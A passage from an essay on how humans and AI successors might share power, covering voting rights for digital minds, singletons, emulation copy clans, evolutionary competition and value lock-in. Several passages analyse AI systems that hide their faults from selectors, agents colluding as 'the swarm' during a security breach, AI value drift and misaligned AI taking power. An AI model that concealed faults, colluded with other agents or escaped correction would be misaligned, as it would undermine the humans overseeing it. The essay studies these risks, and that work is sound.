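This freedom conflicts with Shulman and Bostrom's hope that a digital majority would protect humans because people had designed it to. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that AIs with unpredictable values could be less useful and more dangerous, and suggest it might be wise never to make AIs sophisticated enough to deserve such freedom.

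A possible compromise would let makers instil respect for everyone's basic rights but not support for a party, a company or a person. Similarly, new citizens of many countries swear loyalty to the constitution but may vote for whomever they like. The makers would still have a great deal of influence, though, because they would decide which rights count as basic.

### Who belongs to the people that decides

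A vote cannot settle who belongs to an electorate, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Two proposed solutions are the all-affected principle, which includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle, which includes everyone who has to obey it. If an American dam would dry up a Canadian farmer's river, the farmer has a claim to a say under the all-affected principle. A Canadian who lives and works in Ohio has a claim under both principles.

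The political theorists Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg applied these principles to AI in 2022 and argued that both are incomplete. Laws already affect AI systems and can frustrate the goals of even simple ones. But trees and viruses also have goals in this minimal sense, so the all-affected principle needs an account of whose interests deserve political concern. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg favour interests that depend on conscious experience. Requiring autonomy instead would imply that young children's interests do not count.

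Who gets a vote under the all-subjected principle depends on what it takes to be subject to the law. If legal personality is enough, a parliament could admit a chatbot to the electorate, or exclude a society of emulations, by changing the definition of a legal person. On a stricter reading, a being must be able to follow the law and to judge whether the law's authority is legitimate. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg thought that AI would probably learn to follow the law, despite a 2017 study that found traffic rules too vague and conflicting for self-driving cars to follow reliably. They were much less sure that AI could ever make the moral judgement about legitimacy.

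Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that members of the electorate need both interests that count and the ability to act politically. An AI that suffered but could not reason about laws would fail this test, as an animal does. An AI that reasoned well about justice but felt nothing would also fail, although they think it could be a person.

Some critics would exclude AI altogether. The philosopher Elena Popa argues that AI systems depend too much on human goals to count as independent agents. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued that robots are property, and that people should avoid building any they would owe something to. Popa's objection applies to Robo-Jeeves, but it is much weaker against an emulation, whose goals come from a human life. List holds that a sufficiently autonomous system is a new agent whatever its origin. Bryson's argument is a good reason not to create digital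 citizens, but it doesn't address what a country should do once somebody has created them.

The all-affected principle would protect humans living under successors better than the all-subjected principle, since humans are conscious and would feel the effects of almost any decision about land, energy or climate. However, some theorists want to give people power in proportion to their stakes, which could favour super-beneficiaries over humans. Under the all-subjected principle, successors might impose no laws on humans, as people impose none on deer, and then flood a valley where humans live, without consulting them. Successors might also claim that humans cannot judge the legitimacy of laws too complicated for any human to understand.

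Successors who do not exist yet are harder to include, although the decisions about whether to create them and what desires to give them affect them more than anyone. The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that the all-affected principle, taken literally, covers everyone whom any possible decision might affect. That would include every mind that engineers could ever build, and no representative could speak for minds with directly opposed desires. The all-subjected principle is more practical, but because it gives future successors no say until they exist and full membership soon afterwards, it lets the present electorate design the next one.

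### Designs for sharing government

Neither principle settles how much power each group should have. Humans and digital minds could elect separate chambers, with every law needing a majority in both. Humans would then keep an equal share of legislative power however many copies anyone made. But each chamber could block the other's bills, and deadlock would favour whichever group was doing well under existing law. Officials would also have to decide which chamber represented someone whose brain was half electronic. A sharp division between the two groups might put humans in danger, which is why Grace warned against separate legal systems.

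A narrower veto could cover only laws that threatened basic interests, such as food, air and legal status. Most laws could then pass without human consent, but a court would have to decide which ones the veto covered, and this would give it much of the real power. For example, digital legislators might describe a plan to cool data centres with river water as a technical matter, while the people who drank from the river saw it as a threat to their lives.

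Guardians could represent those unable to speak for themselves, including minds not yet made. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, but merged the office into a general one a few years later. Bostrom and Shulman suggest AIs could be more dependable guardians, because people could make exact copies of a mind committed to enforcing minority rights. If two sides distrusted each other, the less capable side could design the guardian and the more capable side could inspect it for hidden functions. Humans would have to do this while they could still build a capable enough guardian.

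Under federal separation, humans would govern some territories and digital minds others, with a joint body for shared matters such as the climate. Humans could run their own schools and courts without having to win votes in a digital parliament. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a forum post about democracy among emulations, does not feel inconvenienced by having no power over Google, but people can stop using Google more easily than they could leave a government that controlled the only power stations. Separation would therefore protect humans best if they produced their own food and energy. Digital minds living in human territory would need protection too.

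### Minority vetoes when power shifts

Any of these designs might have to preserve humans' share of power after humans had lost the numbers or strength to insist on it. In 1943, Lebanon's leaders agreed to a ratio of six Christians to five Muslims in parliament, based on a 1932 census. The Muslim share of the population grew, and governments avoided holding another census. The ratio was one of several causes of a long civil war, and the 1989 peace agreement replaced it with an equal split of seats.

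Zimbabwe's 1980 independence constitution reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for whites, a small minority, for at least seven years. It also restricted the compulsory purchase of land for ten years. Parliament abolished the reserved seats in 1987, and from 2000 the government seized most white-owned farms. Many black Zimbabweans saw the constitutional protections as a way for whites to keep land that settlers had stolen. Digital citizens might see a human veto the same way if it preserved a very unequal division of resources.

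Belgium is more encouraging. French speakers are about two-fifths of the population, but since 1970 they have had as many cabinet ministers as Dutch speakers, not counting the prime minister, and some laws need a majority in each language group. These rules have survived even though Dutch-speaking Flanders has become much richer than French-speaking Wallonia. But French speakers are a large minority, and the two communities still need each other's cooperation to run the country.

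A veto is least secure when a much stronger majority badly wants what the veto protects. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved a large territory for the Sioux, including the Black Hills, and required the consent of three-quarters of adult Sioux men to give up any of it. In 1877, after prospectors found gold there, Congress took the Black Hills under an agreement that only about a tenth of the men had signed. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

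## Unity, competition and conflict among successors

For much of the eighteenth century, the Iroquois could get better terms from Britain or France by threatening to ally with the other. They lost most of this leverage in 1763, when France gave up its territory on the North American mainland. The Sioux had no second power to turn to when Congress took the Black Hills. Humans might likewise be safer among divided successors. Grace's argument that law could protect the weak depends on there being many strong agents who fear one another. But rivalry could also harm humans, because successors struggling to keep up with one another might have nothing to spare for anyone who slowed them down.

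### What a singleton would be

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. A moral code might also qualify if it was detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world and gave holdouts a reason to join. Holdouts would gain by joining if the code told its followers to treat one another better than they treated everyone else, and people could easily check who was following it.

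A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. But a singleton could limit itself to a few tasks, such as preventing war, and leave its inhabitants to live very differently from one another.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He noted that humans have organised on ever larger scales, from bands to nation states and international bodies, and that better surveillance and lie detection could make central control easier. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes the same trend but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Very uneven economic growth could change that. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. Even this might not be enough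 for conquest, since a country with a small economy can still have great influence if it has nuclear weapons, as North Korea does.

A singleton would make humans' future depend on how one agency behaves. It could end arms races and enforce guarantees to humans that no rival could overturn. But Bostrom notes that a bad singleton could not be corrected in the ways an ordinary state can. When a state ruins itself, its people can emigrate or learn from their neighbours, and other states may overtake it.

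### Copies of one mind as a single agent

A singleton might be easier to build from copies of one mind than from billions of separate people. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion to further the group's aims.

This willingness would be worth a lot of money. Suppose an emulated accountant does her best work during one hour on a Tuesday morning, when she is rested and interested. Her employer could save her state then and start a new copy from it for each short job, deleting the copy afterward to free the computer for the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than about an hour. The group could also try thousands of teaching methods on different copies, keep the copy that learned best,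 and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist both practices.

Once unrestricted copying had driven wages down, a lineage with even a modest advantage could outbid the others for computers. Only a few people would need to be willing to found such lineages, because they could make billions of copies. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, provided that a recent copy carried on. Shulman also made the argument about AI programs in general in a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

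The main political effect would be uniform loyalty. A ruler could staff the army, police and civil service with copies of one thoroughly tested mind, and replace each copy soon, before it had time to change its views. There could be one such copy for every other resident. Shulman notes that the same method could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny.

Unity within a copy clan could make war between clans more likely. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, although the retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary individuals would be strongly deterred by a 90% chance of death. A clan could treat the same losses as routine deletion, then use the spoils to build new computers and replace its lost members. To deter it, an enemy would have to threaten its backups, chip factories and power stations.

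Clans that distrusted each other could try mutual inspection, using a joint version of the digital inspector that forgets what it has seen. Shulman proposes teams of copies from each clan, running inside a program whose code anyone can read. A team would search for forbidden weapons and report only in short public messages. If enough clans joined, the scheme would amount to a singleton. However, code that anyone can read may still hide a trick. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants wrote software that appeared to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons. An object containing very little fissile material could fool the winning program, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

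### When copies diverge

Copies stay alike only while they have similar experiences. Suppose a clan sends one copy to run a mine and another to negotiate with humans. After five years, the miner knows a lot about drilling, and she resents the negotiator for promising away half the ore. The clan could reset both to their common saved state, but it would lose five years of experience from each. It could instead use the miner as a new template, but her resentment would come with her skill. Resets therefore keep a clan united partly by limiting what its members learn.

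Hanson argues in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different jobs, and that the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also observes that evolution and human organisations have produced close agreement on values within a brain or a team, but much less within a species or a nation. He thinks property rights and contracts could supply most of the gains that Shulman describes. For example, an emulation could agree before its life began that it would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. He concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than ours.

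Hanson is probably right about the economy, which needs many kinds of worker. But a government needs much less variety to stay in power. Guards and inspectors do similar work, and a ruler may well prefer loyal, mediocre guards to brilliant, independent-minded ones. One clan could control the police and the army while many other kinds of mind did everything else, and that could be enough for a singleton.

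### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Nobody can test these ideas on emulations yet, but researchers have studied how today's AI systems behave in groups. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot, which then grows by 60% and is split equally. If both put in everything, each finishes the round with 16 points. A selfish player would put in nothing, because each point returns only 0.8 to the player who contributes it, while two members of the same Shulman superorganism would put in everything.

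Long and Teplica had four language models play a game in which they contributed points, and told them either that they were playing another AI agent or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When told it was playing itself, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less on average if instructed to prioritise collective welfare, but about 3.0 points more if instructed to maximise its own score. After Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the rules and asking for reasoning, most of the differences fell below one point. These models therefore had no stable tendency to cooperate with themselves, although a false label is a weak test of how they would treat a real copy. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering often became free-riders in a similar game, so greater intelligence alone may not bring unity.

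*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested what makes AI agents take sides by putting them into about 4,400 small societies, typically of eight, divided into groups with meaningless names such as Blue and Gold. After ten rounds of sharing out points, each agent had to choose between a member of its own group and a member of the other. When the agent lost nothing by giving, the label alone produced strong favouritism. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, gave its own side about 6.2 more points out of ten. When it could keep points for itself, the gap shrank to about 1.8, but grew by another 3.8 if it had watched the groups favour their own members. This history added roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and agents extended the favouritism to strangers who merely carried the right label.

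Chen then scripted the histories that agents saw. Favouritism nearly vanished when agents had seen both groups treated equally, and it reversed when they had seen their own group favour the other. Three recent models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, divided points almost evenly after ordinary play, but Astra responded strongly to a scripted history of polarised groups. If successors resembled these agents, their loyalties would depend heavily on what they had seen others do, and an early conflict between groups of AIs might lead later AIs to expect more conflict.

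Group membership also affects what AI agents believe. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when groups weren't mentioned, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. When the groups were AIs and humans, the figures were 17.4% for AI peers and 11.8% for human ones. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. The differences were also much smaller than in a 1990 experiment on people, in which conformity was 32% without groups, 58% with the person's own group and 8% with the other.

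Soffer and colleagues also cite an investigation of a real security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents involved called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and pressed one another hard to conform. Current agents can evidently form groups quickly, but neither the experiments nor this incident shows the lasting, tested loyalty that Shulman's argument requires.

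### Evolution without anyone in charge

If successors remained divided, competition would gradually change what they were like. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two bleak ways this could happen. In the first, emulations can hire specialised mental modules to do arithmetic, choose words or even make personal decisions for them. Emulations that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, and competitors push them out. In the end there may be only modules trading with other modules, none of them conscious and so none able to enjoy their civilisation's immense wealth.

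In the second scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work. Humour, love, games and music have disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom does not predict either outcome. He argues that evolution's good record so far does not guarantee good results in future, partly because human comfort depends on unusual conditions. Most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible, and humans reproduce slowly enough that economies have been able to grow faster than populations. Emulations that could copy themselves freely would use up any surplus almost at once. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) imagine a happier world of very diverse agents who form fluid coalitions because abundance has freed them from competing for resources. But that abundance would last only as long as something limited their numbers.

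One hope is that art and play would survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow one, and people throw lavish parties for similar reasons. Bostrom doubts that advanced minds would need such displays, because an auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, much as lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches.

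In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, including AIs, and that species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage. A system can be selfish in this sense without a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an example in which AIs help people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. People adopt the new systems because they work better, and so lose some control over them.

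The argument is weaker while humans do the selecting. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that got on with them, and customers can drop AI systems that cause them trouble. But customers can only drop systems whose faults they notice, so selection would also favour systems that hide their faults well. If AI systems decided which AI systems to copy, the comparison with dogs would no longer apply.

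### A small advantage over a long time

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming, although nobody had decided that the whole species should farm.

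A very small advantage can have the same effect. Suppose that 1% of digital minds care only about making copies, and their number grows by 2.0% a year. The other 99% keep some time for music and friendship, and grow by 1.8%. The ratio between the groups starts at 1 to 99 and changes by a factor of 1.02/1.018 each year. They are equal after *t* years, where

(1.02/1.018)ᵗ = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.02/1.018) ≈ 2,340.

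After another 2,340 years, the copiers make up 99% of the population. They have not attacked anyone, and there are more music lovers than ever. If the same rates were weekly instead of yearly, which is possible for minds that can copy themselves, the two groups would be equal in size after about 45 years.

Neither group could grow for that long. If they began with eight billion minds in total, there would be more than 10²⁸ after 2,340 years, and each mind's share of the Earth would weigh less than a gram. But even with a limit on total numbers, the copiers would take over from the music lovers if they filled vacant places slightly faster.

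Several other things could stop the copiers. A government could tax them until their growth fell to 1.8%. Their advantage would also vanish if about one copier in 500 took up music each year, although converts in the other direction would speed up the takeover. Secure borders would let music lovers keep what they had, but the copiers could still claim most of whatever nobody owned yet. The advantage also might not last, since the best way to get rich or win a war has changed many times over the past 2,340 years. Assadi points out that such rapid change prevents any one set of practices from taking over completely, but that small advantages would have time to take effect if technological progress eventually stopped.

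Bostrom distinguishes between being driven to extinction and shrinking as a share of the population, but he would regard both as disasters because the winners would use resources that could have supported better lives.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders that lets each community ignore its competitors. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

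P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Giving each of these a 50% probability yields at least 12.5%. Getting the result below 1% would require about 80% confidence in each condition, assuming the earlier ones had failed. Assadi adds that the figure should be lower if humanity may die out or lose control to AI first. The formula also assumes that competition would never produce the outcome people wanted by chance.

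Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution. A country that taxed mindless outsourcing and subsidised worthwhile lives would fall behind countries that did neither, and might have to give up the policy. Assadi is more hopeful about cooperation without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them, moved along one place each day, and enforced the system themselves. But Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a stable alliance or even a shared moral code, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

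### Whether good values can compete

In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith divides the problem of competition in two. One part is competition that leaves everyone worse off. For example, two countries in an arms race would both rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so both want an agreement. Carlsmith is optimistic that future technology will make such agreements easier to reach, although the parties would still need a way to commit to them.

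The harder problem is that good values might themselves be a disadvantage. If someone who wants happy people competes with a machine that wants paperclips, both need resources first, so the person can copy everything the machine does until it is time to use those resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named this idea the "strategy-stealing assumption". Carlsmith thinks it may fail against "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the first galaxy, even for paperclips, would not do this. Nobody could persuade the locusts to slow down, because they would not regard the burning as a waste.

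Good agents might also refuse to lie or to cause suffering, and might devote more resources to making sure that their descendants shared their values. Carlsmith mentions protecting frail biological humans as another possible handicap. Successors who kept their promises to humans would be at a disadvantage against rivals who did not, so humans would have reason to want those promises to bind every successor, or at least every powerful one.

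Carlsmith's answer to locusts is to prevent anyone from creating them or keep them from becoming powerful, but this frightens him too, because whoever had the power to do it could also suppress harmless newcomers or halt all change. He compares this danger to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him.

Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with any mind that can reflect on itself. Competitiveness may not be a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Even so, he thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly turn out so badly that people should not simply let it happen.

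### Many species with no common authority

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Dark Skies* (2020), and the philosopher Émile Torres, in a 2018 article on space colonisation, argue that settling space would increase conflict, contrary to some writers' hope that having more room would reduce it. Settlers on different worlds would adapt to different conditions, partly by altering their own bodies and minds, gradually becoming separate species with different beliefs and ways of life. No common government could keep the peace among them. They would also have terrible weapons. Deudney stresses that a society able to steer asteroids away from a planet could also steer them towards it. Each species would have reason to fear the others and perhaps to attack first, as in Hobbes's state of nature. Torres concludes that humanity should delay colonising space for as long as possible, and Deudney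 also opposes large-scale settlement.

Distance makes a common government much less likely across different stars than within the solar system. A radio message from Earth reaches Mars in about 22 minutes at most, and eighteenth-century Britain governed parts of India even though letters took months to arrive. The nearest star beyond the Sun, however, is more than four light years away, so a government on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply and could learn of a rebellion there only after it had ended.

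But distance would also protect people. An invasion fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to arrive from the nearest star. If the defenders saw it leave, they would have 38 years to prepare, and would meet it with weapons decades newer than its own. Assadi compares this security to that of hunter-gatherers on remote islands, who kept their way of life as long as farmers could not reach them by sea.

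Destroying a target would be easier than invading it. A one-tonne object travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about twice the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If it travelled at 99% of the speed of light, its victims would have only about two weeks between seeing the launch and being hit. Scattered habitats would be harder to wipe out than a planet, and the survivors could strike back. It is too early to say which side would have the advantage, and Carlsmith is surprised that so many people confidently tell him defence would win.

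Conquering another star system would gain a species little. The conqueror would spend decades travelling to a system made of much the same elements as its own, and it could get most useful knowledge by radio. This is a good argument against expecting wars of plunder, but it doesn't answer Deudney and Torres, who describe species attacking out of fear. A better reply to them is that a first strike is itself very risky. The attacker would have to be confident, from information years out of date, that it could destroy everyone able to retaliate. The attack would also show every other species that the attacker was dangerous.

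Ćirković doubts that advanced civilisations would want to expand. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads indefinitely, with a "city-state", which stays compact and uses its resources more and more efficiently. He argues that the urge to fill every available space comes from biological evolution, so beings who no longer reproduced biologically would have little reason to keep it. Communication delays would also make a large civilisation less efficient. A compact civilisation would not soon run out of energy, because nuclear fusion in a star turns less than 1% of its mass into usable energy, and much more is available from the gravity of the dead star.

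He adds political reasons for staying small. Conquest takes far more resources when the victims resist, and an empire's rulers may turn its huge forces on its own citizens. He points to the long history of city-states in Greece, Italy, Mesopotamia and elsewhere, though he admits that this is his weakest evidence. Astronomers have found no sign of a civilisation that spans a galaxy. This gives his view some support, but one would equally expect it if intelligent life were extremely rare.

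The growth example shows the main weakness in his argument. Even if 99 civilisations in 100 stayed at home, the other one could end up with nearly all of the space, because selection does not require biology, only differences that are passed on and that affect how fast things spread. Ćirković mentions a proposal that efficient city-states might contain would-be empires, but the city-states would then need weapons and alliances, and might come to resemble those empires.

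Deudney, Torres and Bostrom would therefore all have reason to care whether successors unite before they disperse through space. Shulman warns that emulations would have to form a singleton before dispersing, because dispersal would make coordination infeasible. Even if a government wrote a constitution for its colonists before they left, they could change it when they arrived.

A copy clan might try to avoid this by putting the same saved mind on every ship and having the colonists reset to it every few years. The colonies could then share the same aims even after centuries without contact. But each colony would have to carry out the resets itself, and if one decided to stop, nobody could get there in time to make it continue.

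## Lock-in: how far one generation could bind all later ones

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world is very likely to persist for an extremely long time. A copy clan that kept resetting its members to one saved mind would be attempting it. Many rulers have wanted their arrangements to last forever, but none has had the means. AI might allow humans to fix the terms of succession permanently, or allow successors to fix terms they preferred instead.

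### What counts as lock-in

In *Value lock-in notes* (2021), the physicist Jess Riedel defines values as locked in if a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) holds them and never changes them. The lock-in is global if it covers all life that comes from Earth. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Value lock-in* has a looser definition, which requires only that the values shaping the long-term future "can no longer be altered", whatever the reason.

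These early discussions were sketchy. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this may be the most important century, relied on Riedel's informal notes and called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. The fullest treatment is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. They base these likelihoods on the probabilities a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations.

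Imagine a dictator who could free his slaves tomorrow but, given his character, never will. Slavery is locked in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, but not under the wiki's, because he could end it. The first definition seems right, since the slaves will stay slaves. It also covers cases without a ruler. If rival groups of settlers left for different stars and could never again form a common government, their disunity would be locked in under this definition, but not under Riedel's earlier one.

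A drawback of the broad definition, which its authors acknowledge, is that it treats a rash decision that nobody can undo the same as the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a new argument. The two are very different politically, because people who disagree with the thoughtful society can at least try to persuade it.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, sort possible futures into four classes, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, undergoes radical technological transformation, or spreads into space. They count any civilisation that traces back to present-day humans as human, even if robots run it, so in their scheme succession would change civilisation's course without ending it.

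Lock-in could happen in any of the four classes. A world government might freeze technology to preserve the status quo, although Baum and colleagues doubt that the status quo could last, if only because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. A catastrophe might lock in a poorer world without anyone choosing it. Industry has arisen independently only once, in Britain, and people rebuilding after a collapse would lack the most accessible fossil fuels, which their ancestors would have already burned. Deliberate lock-in of detailed values would occur mostly in the futures with transformative technology.

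### Why past regimes did not last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give four main reasons why past governments changed or fell, one of which is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost the Second World War. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave its government a reason to rearm.

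Ageing and death also bring change, because a new leader may want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would have held power only about four years longer. Most would apparently have lost power soon afterwards for other reasons, so immortality alone would not keep a dictator in office.

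New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finally, people rebel. Revolts sometimes succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, and sometimes even though the regime's supporters fight back.

AI could weaken each of these causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI officials would not age. Invention would stop disrupting society once people had discovered everything there was to discover. It might stop earlier if one coalition was so far ahead that no invention could make its rivals a threat. Loyal machines would not join a coup, and with enough of them a regime could defeat any rebellion by the rest of the population.

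Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that their list is complete. The list is a good reason to reject the simple argument that no regime will last because none has so far. But a regime without the weaknesses on the list might have others that nobody has yet had the chance to observe.

### Preserving a set of values

A regime that wants to last has to preserve its aims. Written records help, but people today can only guess what the Bible's writers would have thought about cloning. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds and consult them. These might be emulations of the founders, or AI systems that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. The preserved aims could be as specific as reverence for one religion or as broad as a rule that all major decisions must be democratic.

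Copying would protect the stored minds from accidents. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its founding values and compares them once a year, repairing any copy that differs from the majority. Each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted during the year, independently of the others. The majority fails only if at least three copies become corrupted in the same year, and the probability of this is

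10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001.

That is about once in 100,000 years, whereas a single copy would last a century on average.

An institution with an annual failure risk of *p* survives a million years with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. To have an even chance, it needs a *p* of about 7 in 10 million. The five copies would have only about a 1 in 19,000 chance. Seven copies would reduce the annual risk to about 3.4 in 10 million and raise the chance of lasting a million years to 71%.

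Real computer memory is much more reliable than these imaginary copies. In the forum discussion of the report, *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden estimated how to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. If a computer stored every bit five times and corrected errors daily, he calculated a 99.99% chance that the data would survive random memory errors. To guard against accidents such as earthquakes, he would keep five of these sets in different places, for a total of 25 times the original storage. When a commenter asked whether this would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against its competitors, Finnveden replied that it would take few resources if done only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of the civilisation's main decision-makers.

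The weakest assumption in all these calculations is that the copies fail independently. If there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of something corrupting every copy at once, the institution would have less than an even chance of lasting 7,000 years, even with a million copies. Keeping the copies far apart protects against fires and meteors, but not against a mistake that all of them are prone to make.

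In the same discussion, the computer scientist Wei Dai imagined a civilisation that has locked in the aim of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs discovers an argument for a new design of pleasure-producing matter, supposedly twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AIs would accept it because they share the same flaw in reasoning. If they voted, they would unanimously replace the old design with one that did not serve their original aim.

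Finnveden agreed that any civilisation that kept thinking about its values would face some risk of this kind. It could reduce the risk by repeating its reasoning under many different conditions. It could also forbid all its AIs to do anything resembling philosophy, but he thought this was a bad idea. Dai doubted that a ban would work, because people often have to answer philosophical questions to decide how to use a new technology safely. A more varied group of minds would be less likely to share a flaw but more likely to disagree about what the founders wanted.

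### Acting on the values and preventing drift

Stored values have no effect unless somebody acts on them, and human institutions have to delegate that work to people who also want promotion, sex and survival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI could eventually be more dependable than people, because engineers could test it in many simulated crises and perhaps learn to interpret its reasoning. They admit that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, a difficulty known as the alignment problem.

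Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban its competitors. Its values would not have to match the founders' values exactly, because founders might prefer one slightly imperfect transfer of values to AI over an endless series of imperfect transfers from parents to children. If nobody solves the alignment problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, so ordinary human politics would probably not continue in that case either.

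An AI that began with the right values might still develop different ones as it learned, without anyone choosing the change. Error correction cannot prevent this value drift, because a new experience can change the AI's aims even when the computer is working perfectly.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision. Suppose the founders told their institution to preserve democracy, and 10,000 years later some citizens want to merge their minds before voting. The institution could start 100 copies of the original AI, explain the situation to each in a different order, and see whether they agreed. It could also describe its current officials' plans to a copy. If the copy was appalled, the officials might have drifted from what the founders intended. For routine work, the institution could reset its AIs often and have other AIs supervise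 them.

But learning can look like drift. A judge from 1800, revived today and told that women vote and sit in parliament, might conclude that the country had abandoned its principles. An institution that always deferred to its original judges would suppress moral progress along with corruption. Frequent resets and tests could also harm the AIs if they are moral patients, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, although that would not deter an unscrupulous ruler.

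### Keeping everyone else from interfering

The last step assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, in effect a singleton. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution could survive both natural disasters and its enemies. They cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. This equals one in a million per year, which is above the limit of 7 in 10 million. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years would be about 37%, so a lasting institution would have to be hardier than humanity. It probably could be, because the dust from a large asteroid or volcano kills mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, and machines could run on nuclear power.

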